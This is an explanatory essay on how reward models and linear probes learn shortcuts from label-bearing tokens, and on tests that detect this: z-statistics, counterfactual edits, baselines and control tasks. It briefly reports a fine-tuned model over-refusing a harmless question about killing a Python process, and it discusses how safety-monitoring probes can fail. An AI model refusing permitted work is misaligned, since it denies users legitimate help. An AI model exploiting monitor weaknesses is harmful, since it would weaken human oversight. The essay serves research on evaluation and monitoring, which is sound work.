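# Shortcut learning on label-bearing tokens in reward models and probes

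## Reward models, probes and tokens that predict the label

Reward models and probes are classifiers built on top of a large language model. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. A probe takes the language model's internal activity on a piece of text and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Both learn from labelled examples, and examples with the same label often share particular words. A label-bearing token is a word, or a piece of one, whose presence predicts the training label, for whatever reason. A classifier can score very well by learning a shortcut, which is a rule that relies on such tokens and ignores the quality or concept its makers wanted to measure.

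### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. These come from a fixed vocabulary that includes common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer does two things. An attention mechanism brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The layer adds both outputs to the vector that was already there:

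new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector at a given layer and token position. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

The last token can attend to the whole text, so its hidden state can carry information about everything before it. This is why reward models and many probes read only the last position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each layer as adding to a shared stream that keeps what earlier layers added. This is slightly too strong, since a later layer can cancel an earlier one's addition. Because layers add to the stream, traces of the exact wording can survive alongside whatever the model has computed about meaning, and a classifier on top can use either.

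### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x and two responses, one marked chosen (y⁺) and the other rejected (y⁻). The marks are judgments, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reasonable annotators may disagree and that an annotator may favour a confident but wrong answer.

To turn such choices into a training signal, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes the derivation from there. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, and the probability becomes σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z)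 = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model supplies the scores. Its loss on one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice:

−ln σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

The loss is 0.69 when both responses get the same score, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

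In the standard design, a linear head computes the score r = u·h, where u is a vector of weights and h is the hidden state of the response's last token. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, added such a head to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Training usually adjusts the language model along with the head. An alternative design, the implicit reward model, derives the score from the probability that the language model gives the response.

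### How a probe learns from hidden states

A probe leaves the language model alone. The researcher runs labelled texts through the frozen model, stores the hidden states from one layer, and fits a small classifier to them. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

probability of the label = σ(w·h + b)

with a weight vector w and an offset b as the only things to learn. The loss is again a negative log-probability, this time of the correct label, averaged over the examples. Most researchers add a penalty on the squared length of w, which discourages extreme weights.

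In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, for example, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few tokens. They labelled the originals grammatical and the copies ungrammatical, then trained a probe on each layer to separate the two sets using the hidden state of each sentence's last token, generally a punctuation mark. They kept the best probe; those on middle layers generally did best. Other probes pool over token positions. The simplest one that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* applies its weights w to every token's hidden state and averages the results.

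### Accuracy, AUROC and the choice of test data

A reward model's accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. A tie counts as half, so a model that gives every response the same score has an accuracy of 50%.

A probe usually scores single texts instead of pairs. Measuring its accuracy then requires a threshold above which a score counts as "yes", and a bad threshold can make a good probe look poor. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates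 the classes well but ranks them in reverse.

Either number depends heavily on where the test items come from. The default is a random split, with most of the labelled items used for training and the rest for testing. This test is in-distribution because the same process produced both parts. A shifted test set differs from the training data in some way, such as style, topic or source.

A probe's performance can drop substantially on new data, depending on what changes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones, using exam questions in textbook prose. They then varied one thing at a time. Testing on new medical specialties lowered AUROC by about 0.03, and rewriting the held-out items as patient questions,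 clinical notes or internet slang lowered it by about 0.10. Moving to two other collections of medical exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21, even though both used the same multiple-choice format as the training source. When the researchers rewrote questions from the harder collection in the style of the training set, they found that style did not account for the drop. They infer that the probe's signal depends partly on the dataset's structure. That seems a fair reading, though the experiment does not show which part of the structure is responsible.

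Reward models show the same sort of drop. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which reward models with a linear head ranked 75% of ordinary held-out chat pairs correctly, and 69% of the same pairs after another language model had reworded the responses.

### Why both face the same problem

Reward models and probes are trained in nearly the same way. If the hidden states are fixed, the difference between two rewards is u·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is then logistic regression on h⁺ − h⁻. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

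Suppose that hidden states contain a direction along which every chosen response lies further out than its rejected partner. If u points in that direction, the loss falls towards zero as u gets longer. The same holds for a probe and its w. Neither loss has a term for the property the annotators had in mind, so the direction could encode helpfulness, length or the presence of one particular word. Penalising long weight vectors does not help much, because the penalty favours directions along which the classes lie far apart, and a frequent word with a strong effect on the hidden state can easily create one.

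The loss gradient from each training pair is scaled by σ(r(x,y⁻) − r(x,y⁺)), the probability that the model gives to the wrong response. This factor falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to below 0.01 at a gap of 5 points. Once a word alone has produced a wide gap on every pair, those pairs contribute almost no gradient for learning anything else. The classifier won't always learn the word first, because the order depends on how easily each feature can be read from the hidden states, not on the loss function alone.

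In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) divide the features of a response into those that carry the desired traits and those that merely accompany them in the training data, such as length or tone. They observe that training can lower a reward model's Bradley–Terry loss through the second group. In their example, most chosen responses agree with the user, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly and misranks test pairs in which the better response disagrees.

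### An example with "yes" and "no"

Take a preference set whose makers want a reward model to favour responses that agree with the user. Each prompt contains an opinion. Every chosen response agrees and contains the word "yes"; every rejected response disagrees and contains the word "no". At least two rules fit these data perfectly:

- Give the higher score to the response that agrees with the user.
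- Give the higher score to the response that contains "yes".

Testing on a random split cannot distinguish the two rules. The held-out pairs come from the same process, so in each pair the response that agrees is also the one with "yes". Both rules therefore rank every held-out pair the same way and reach 100%. A larger test set or new opinions on new topics would not help, as long as the responses keep their wording.

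The rules give different results only when the presence of "yes" doesn't match agreement. If the responses are "absolutely" and "not really", the agreement rule still gets the pair right, but the "yes" rule scores them equally because neither contains "yes", so its expected accuracy is 50%. If the user writes, "You don't think the plan is ready, do you?", the response that agrees is "No, it isn't" and the one that disagrees is "Yes, it is". On such pairs, the agreement rule's accuracy stays at 100% and the "yes" rule's accuracy drops to zero.

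Razin and colleagues built a real dataset very close to this one. Their prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses end in "yes" or "sure" and the rejected ones in "no" or "never". They drew 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts at random. The lead-ins differ as well: "In my view, the answer is" occurs only in chosen responses and "My judgement:" only in rejected ones, so a rule about the word "judgement" would fit the data too. (Real preference data are messier, but they too can contain several overlapping cues of this kind, and nobody has to plant them.)

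On the 40 unseen prompts with the original wording, the linear-head and implicit reward models both had perfect accuracy. When the researchers swapped in paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the linear-head models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got about 2% right. Even the simple "yes" rule would have scored 50% on the paraphrases through ties, so a score near zero needs some further explanation in how implicit reward models learn.

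A probe for agreement would have the same ambiguity. If every text labelled "agrees" contains "yes", a high AUROC on held-out texts doesn't show whether the probe detects a representation of agreement or only the word "yes" in the model's hidden state.

### What depends on the answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's responses, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A reward model that had learned the "yes" rule would push the language model towards saying "yes". Lambert calls the reward model the optimization target of the early recipe behind ChatGPT. Newer recipes rely more on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, but the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, still uses preference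 reward models in its final stage.

Researchers first used probes to study what models have learned, and probes are now also used for monitoring. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They also found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. For the scientific use, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers usually infer from a probe's good performance that the model has learned information relevant to the property. Belinkov considers it much less obvious what good performance shows, partly because a probe can memorise patterns in its own training data.

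Wang and colleagues make this type of inference when they suggest that language models learn, to some extent, to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Their evidence comes from testing the probe on judgment sets assembled by linguists and on six other languages, rather than on held-out copies of their own damaged sentences. On most of these tests, the probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than the language model's own probabilities did. It did worse than those probabilities on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, which is expected if the probe detects grammar rather than plausibility.

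## When a predictive token is a shortcut and when it is evidence

A token that predicts the label may be good evidence for it. In a film review, "amazing" usually accompanies praise because of what the word means. Finding a label-bearing token is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has learned a shortcut.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish shortcuts from other decision rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

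Their toy example is a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would fit these pictures. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the label.

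This definition depends on which new data someone tries. Some correlations hold almost everywhere without being causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because the phase of the moon drives both, so a model could predict tides from brightness quite well. For reward models, a safer test is whether the rule tracks the intended property, because using a reward model changes the data. If it rewards exclamation marks, the language model in training will produce more of them in good and bad responses alike, and a long-standing correlation between exclamation marks and quality can disappear.

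*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, meaning one that it ought not to use. Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, matched what a human would use, or could cause harm.

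### The statistical criterion

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, holding that every correlation between a single word and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so doesn't judge a review by that word alone. They argue that in a dataset that really tests understanding, knowing one word should leave every label equally likely.

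To find words that violate this condition, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the token occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that come with a given label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the token carried no information (½ for two equally common labels). The result is the distance between p̂ and p₀ in standard errors. A word that occurs 9 times, always with the same label, has a z of 3. A word that occurs 10,000 times and goes with that label 55% of the time has a z of 10, so a slight lean in a common word can be much stronger evidence of bias than a perfect lean in a rare one.

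Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three labels, p₀ is ⅓. They corrected the significance threshold for the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, which raised it to a z of about 5. A very large number of words exceeded this threshold, and "for" and "to" had the highest scores for the "neither" label.

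They then checked whether a model trained on SNLI had learned these associations by giving it single words as input. The model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. On RTE, a dataset for a similar task with about a hundredth as much data, the gap was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the models may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

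They explain the leanings with a simple model of human bias. Suppose the person building the dataset throws away a fraction r of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then appears with the other label with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 0.5 when r is 0 and 0.67 when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this probability, but z keeps growing with the square root of n.

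### Exclamation marks in a set of polite answers

A recent preference dataset contains an unusually clean example of a predictive token. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) found that training a reward model to prefer harmful advice in one field, such as medicine, made it prefer harmful advice in others too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses gave sound advice and the politer one was labeled as chosen. An exclamation mark appears in 41% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones. One chosen response ends "I hope you find relief soon!"

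Consider a rule that looks only for the mark. It ranks 41% of the pairs correctly and gives both responses the same score in the other 59%, where ties count as half:

0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.5 = 0.705

So the rule has an accuracy of 70.5% without any information about politeness beyond one punctuation mark.

For z, count each response with a mark once and take n to be 410, which is 41% of 1,000. All 410 are chosen responses, so p̂ is 1. Half of all responses are chosen, so p₀ is 0.5:

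z = (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25/410) ≈ 20.2

In a sample of 100 such pairs, n would be 41 and z would be 6.4. Both values of z are above the threshold of 5 that Gardner and colleagues' correction implies for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. The rule's accuracy is 70.5% in both cases, because z measures how certain the association is and is a poor measure of how much a classifier could gain from it.

The exclamation mark isn't the only cue. The chosen responses are also 29% longer on average and contain 37% more hedging words. Training on these pairs made the reward model more sensitive to hedging. On 799 test pairs, the rank correlation between the model's score gap and the difference in hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26 after training. The control model built on Llama also preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of the test pairs, whereas the original model never did. Puri and Prakash suggest that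 hedging may be responsible, since the harmful responses in the test set hedge more, but they also point out that the harmful responses are more reassuring, as the polite ones are. These figures aren't enough to tell whether the model uses the exclamation mark, which would take an experiment that changes only the mark.

### The causal criterion

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, build their definition on exactly this kind of edit. Let Z be an aspect of the text that should not affect the prediction. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z, with everything else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

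f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. In the politeness data, Z could be the choice between a full stop and an exclamation mark. "I hope you find relief soon." is still a kind thing to write, so a reward model that tracks politeness should score the response about the same with either ending. (The mark may add a little warmth, which would justify a small change, though hardly one that reverses the ranking.) Deleting the whole sentence is different. It makes the response less polite, and the score should fall.

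*DynaCF* (2026) applies the idea to reward models by rewriting the chosen response, leaving the prompt and the rejected response unchanged, and measuring how much the score gap changes. If the gap goes from 2 points to −0.5, the change is 2.5 and the preference has flipped. The rewrites keep the task-relevant content and neutralise surface properties such as formatting, verbosity and tone. Neutralising tone makes sense for a reward model that should measure correctness. On Puri and Prakash's control pairs, however, the same rewrite would remove the property that the labels record, so the causal criterion can be applied only after someone has specified which property is being measured.

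Editing text is not always possible, and in ordinary data nobody observes the same review both as it is and as it might have been. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what invariance implies for data that researchers can observe. The answer depends on how the labels arose:

- Where the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, an invariant predictor's output is independent of Z among examples with the same label.
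- Where the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the output is independent of Z across all examples.

These two conditions are generally incompatible, so a researcher who misjudges the direction of causation will check for the wrong one. Satisfying the right one doesn't prove that a predictor ignores Z, since the predictor can satisfy it on average and still respond to Z on individual texts. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which applies the framework to reward models with response length as Z, also describes independence as necessary but not sufficient.

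### Why the criteria come apart

A high z does not by itself mean that a classifier should ignore a word. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that whether a word predicts the label and whether it affects the label are separate questions.

Suppose 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. Then 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, and in a large sample "pizza" will have a very high z. But the word doesn't affect the label, since replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review just as positive.

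The reverse also happens. Suppose a dataset consists of four sentences, all equally common:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | positive |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | negative |

"Wasn't" occurs once with each label, and so does "delicious". No word predicts the label alone, so every word has a z of zero. But the words together determine the label, and exchanging "was" for "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of every sentence.

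Eisenstein infers that a correlation between a word and the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. He also shows that if negation is even slightly rarer than its absence, as it usually is in real text, the balance in the table is lost and at least one of the words becomes predictive. A larger grammar would have to meet many more such conditions to stay balanced. With enough data, the statistical test will flag almost every common word, including the ones that carry the meaning.

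Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that balancing a dataset to remove these correlations for single words still lets a model memorise word pairs. A model that has learned "very good" as a positive phrase may misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs only moves the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination leaves the model nothing to learn.

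Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want to test linguistic competence, and they grant that exploiting "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate sentiment labels. They also make an exception to their own rule for the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs with a verb or a noun. The pairing of "have" with "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly, but they don't count it as an artifact because grammar nearly determines the answer. Allowing such exceptions means someone has to judge why a word predicts the label, which z does not show.

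For reward models and probes, the causal criterion is the better definition. Their makers want the score to follow a property, so words that contribute to that property should change the score. The z statistic is still useful for finding tokens worth editing, since it needs only counts.

### "Sorry", "bomb", "happy" and "kill"

The causal criterion needs refining, because a word can affect the label without being enough to determine it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another fitting word replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would change that label to this one. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word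 "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with its context.

The table applies this to four tokens that often come up in work on safety and emotion.

| Token and property | Replace or remove the token | Use the token where the property is absent |
|---|---|---|
| "sorry"; the response is a refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help" → "I can't help": still a refusal | "Sorry for the mix-up. Here are the steps": not a refusal |
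| "bomb"; the request is harmful | "How do I build a bomb?" → "How do I build a shed?": now harmless | "How do I make a bath bomb?": harmless |
| "happy"; the writer expresses happiness | "I'm happy with it" → "I'm bored with it": no longer happy | "I'm not happy with it": unhappy |
| "kill"; the request is harmful | "How do I kill my neighbour?" → "How do I greet my neighbour?": now harmless | "How can I kill a Python process?": harmless |

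In a dataset where these words lean towards one label, all four would have a high z, but only "sorry" is neither necessary nor sufficient in the examples. The response is a refusal because it contains "I can't help", and the apology tends to come with that phrase.

Detecting refusals with lists of stock phrases can miss refusals and can also flag compliant answers. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares one such list with human labels on responses to 50 harmful instructions. The list, which included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot help with that", never flagged a compliant answer, but it caught only 36% of the refusals. A rule that looked for "sorry" alone could not have caught more. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) describes many false positives from responses that complained about a request and then complied. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), pattern matching agreed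 with the majority of three human annotators on 80% of 200 responses and counted too many refusals. For a probe meant to detect apologies, "sorry" would be excellent evidence.

"Bomb" and "kill" are evidence of harm that context can cancel. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B that refused a question about killing a Python process, saying it could not assist with "illegal or harmful activities". The model gave too little weight to "Python process". Training it to ignore "kill" would be the wrong remedy, because the word matters in a question about killing a neighbour. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts built around safety-related words, attributes such refusals to lexical overfitting. A probe for harmful requests can make the same error.

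"Happy" is harder to classify because the answer depends on the probe's purpose. A probe that sorts texts by emotion can reasonably use the word. But the word is a confound if the probe is meant to show that a language model represents happiness as a concept, since a probe that detects the word would give the right label whether or not the model represents the concept. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the same researchers avoided this problem by using 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through events and behaviour, without emotion words, and 96 matched neutral scenes. Probes on six language models separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000, so they cannot have depended on words like "happy".

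The probes may still have depended on other words. Banning "happy" doesn't prevent a probe from relying on words like "laughed" and "birthday". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion or use a synonym. It used static word vectors, which are the same in every context and so contain no understanding of the story. Averages of these vectors were enough to reproduce the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded and that the decoding carries over to new topics. Directions built from the stories outperformed directions built from the emotion words alone by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC, but the emotion words' own vectors accounted for most of the result. In the experiment with the 96 emotional scenes, the probes reached their perfect score in early layers, where the model has done little to combine words into meaning. This makes an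 explanation based on vocabulary harder to dismiss.

### The argument from held-out accuracy

High accuracy on held-out data is the usual reason for believing that a classifier has learned the intended property. The full argument has three premises:

1. The classifier gets a high share of held-out examples right.
2. The held-out examples come from the same process as the training examples but were not among them, so the classifier can't have succeeded by memorising individual examples.
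3. Of the rules that the classifier could have learned, only one that tracks the property would get so many of these examples right.

Therefore, the classifier has learned a rule that tracks the property.

When the test data share a cue with the training data, premise 3 is false, even if the other two are true. Premise 2 contributes to the problem, because the process that put the cue into the training set also put it into the test set. For example, 70% accuracy on held-out pairs from Puri and Prakash's control data would be no reason to think that a reward model detects politeness.

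An accuracy of 95% would rule out the exclamation mark as the whole explanation, but not the mark combined with length, hedging and stock phrases of sympathy. How impressive a score is depends on how accurate the best available shortcut would be. A bag-of-words baseline, a classifier based only on which words occur, can help estimate that.

In the earlier example with "yes" and "no", the shortcut and the intended rule both get every held-out pair right. A perfect score is therefore equally likely under either, so it should not change anyone's belief about which one the classifier learned.

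Selecting models by held-out accuracy can even favour the shortcut. Suppose a reward model judges politeness correctly in 90% of pairs, whether or not they contain an exclamation mark. A second model does the same, except that it follows the mark in the 41% of pairs that contain one, where doing so always gives the right answer. Its accuracy is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.9, or 94.1%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would keep the model with the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off in linear regression between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, so that some reliance can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

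Adapting a rule from animal psychology, Geirhos and colleagues propose that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. Their example is rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the high-level ability, but it doesn't show that the simpler explanation is true. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, for example, the reward models with a linear head could have relied on "yes" and "no", but they still ranked every pair correctly after the wording changed.

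Premise 3 becomes plausible again when the test removes the cue or makes it point to the wrong answer. Suppose the test uses 20 politeness pairs with no exclamation marks in either response. A classifier that relied only on exclamation marks would have to guess, and would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. The test must control for other cues in the same way. A failure on such a test may also have causes other than reliance on the cue. Joshi and colleagues tested a model on sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. The model got 94% of these pairs right when they came from its usual dataset, but 56% when they came from HANS, a test set written to expose reliance on shared words. The HANS sentences also contain constructions that are rare in the training data, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so reliance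 on shared words may explain only part of the difference.

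## Tests for reliance on tokens

One way to estimate how well a shortcut could do on a test set is to train a classifier that cannot use the intended property and measure its performance on that set.

### Baselines that ought to fail

A bag-of-words baseline takes three steps:

1. For each text, count how often every word in the vocabulary occurs.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from these counts, using the same training items as the main classifier.
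3. Measure its accuracy on the same test items.

For preference pairs, the baseline's input is the word counts of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The baseline is then a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of word counts. In the earlier example with "yes" and "no", it would reach 100% accuracy.

A partial-input baseline is a model given only part of the input that the task requires. The best-known case is natural language inference, the task behind SNLI, in which a model classifies how a first sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. This should be impossible from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf classifier on only the words and two-word phrases of the hypotheses, and it still performed well. Poliak and colleagues published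 similar baselines in the same year, and *HypoNLI* (2020) takes the term "hypothesis-only bias" from them.

The bias arises because crowd workers saw a premise and had to invent a hypothesis for each label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction says that she is "not taking money" for them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that most strongly lead a hypothesis-only model to predict contradiction.

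*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also beat the majority-class baseline when language models write the hypotheses. On SNLI's own test items, a classifier based on single words reached 64% accuracy and one based on BERT reached 72%, compared with about a third for guessing. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some patterns. This matters for probes because researchers now often have a language model write both the positive and the negative examples.

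For a reward model, the equivalent baseline hides the prompt and scores only the responses. Good performance is weaker evidence of a shortcut here, because politeness and clear writing can be judged without the prompt. The test is informative only when judging the property requires the hidden text. For example, judging whether a response agrees with the user requires knowing the user's opinion.

A strong baseline shows that the data permit a shortcut, but not that another classifier trained on the same data takes it. Srikanth and Rudinger made this distinction in the title of a 2022 paper, *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. A weak baseline rules out only the shortcuts that it could have learned. For example, on the four restaurant sentences with "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing", a linear bag-of-words classifier can score at most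 75%, but a classifier that memorises word pairs scores 100%.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has its own capacity to learn, so it may succeed by memorising a label for each word. It can do this because the hidden state at a word's position usually reveals which word it is. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

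Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this capacity. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to every word in a sentence. The procedure is:

1. Train a probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on test sentences.
2. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary. "Run" might get "adjective".
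3. Relabel the training and test sentences so that every occurrence of a word carries its random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and measure its accuracy on the relabelled test sentences.
5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang used hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so the extra layer mainly made the probe better at memorising. Shrinking that layer to 10 units lowered accuracy to 80.6% on the random tags but only to 97.2% on the real ones. Dropout, the most popular method for restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

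Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which may explain its slightly higher accuracy.

Low selectivity means that memorised words could explain a probe's accuracy. High selectivity means that this kind of probe cannot easily memorise arbitrary labels for a whole vocabulary, but the probe could still rely on a few words. For example, a refusal probe could do badly on a control task with thousands of random word-label pairings and still depend entirely on "sorry", because that requires learning only one word.

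Other researchers object to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but gets a single tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words, so it is not very comparable to the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probing method got 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other experiments. The researchers question the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe.

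*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, and it penalizes complicated probes. But a rule about one word is very compact, so this measure doesn't expose a simple token shortcut.

### How shuffling labels differs from a control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". This leaves out the condition that every occurrence of a word gets the same random label. Without that condition, the probe has no consistent link between words and labels to memorise.

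In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy. They then fully randomised the training and validation labels and tested the resulting probe on the original test set. They interpret a drop in accuracy as a sign that the original probe relied on a meaningful rather than superficial mapping from hidden states to labels.

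A drop in accuracy after shuffling the training labels does not show that a probe detects a concept rather than a token. Suppose that a probe for ambition responds only to the word "aim". Shuffling the labels stops "aim" from predicting them, so accuracy falls to about 50%. The same would happen to a probe that detects ambition itself. Shuffling does show how well a probe can score by luck, which is useful for small datasets.

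Abdelwahab and colleagues also replaced the input tokens with random ones and compressed the hidden states so that the probe had fewer parameters. Neither check distinguishes a probe that detects a concept from one that detects a word, because random input destroys both and one direction in the hidden states is enough to encode the presence of the word "aim".

Restricted shuffling is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help when patched into another run. States from early positions help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can learn only that early positions help more often. Probes trained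 on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

The same design works for tokens. To test a refusal probe, researchers can shuffle the labels among texts that contain "sorry" and, separately, among texts that don't. The table compares the three procedures.

| Labels used for the control probe | What still predicts them | What a large gap from the real probe shows |
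|---|---|---|
| One random label per distinct word | The identity of the word | The probe cannot easily memorise arbitrary labels for words |
| Real labels, shuffled across all texts | Nothing | The hidden states carry some information about the label, possibly just one word |
| Real labels, shuffled among texts that share the cue | The cue | The probe uses information beyond this cue |

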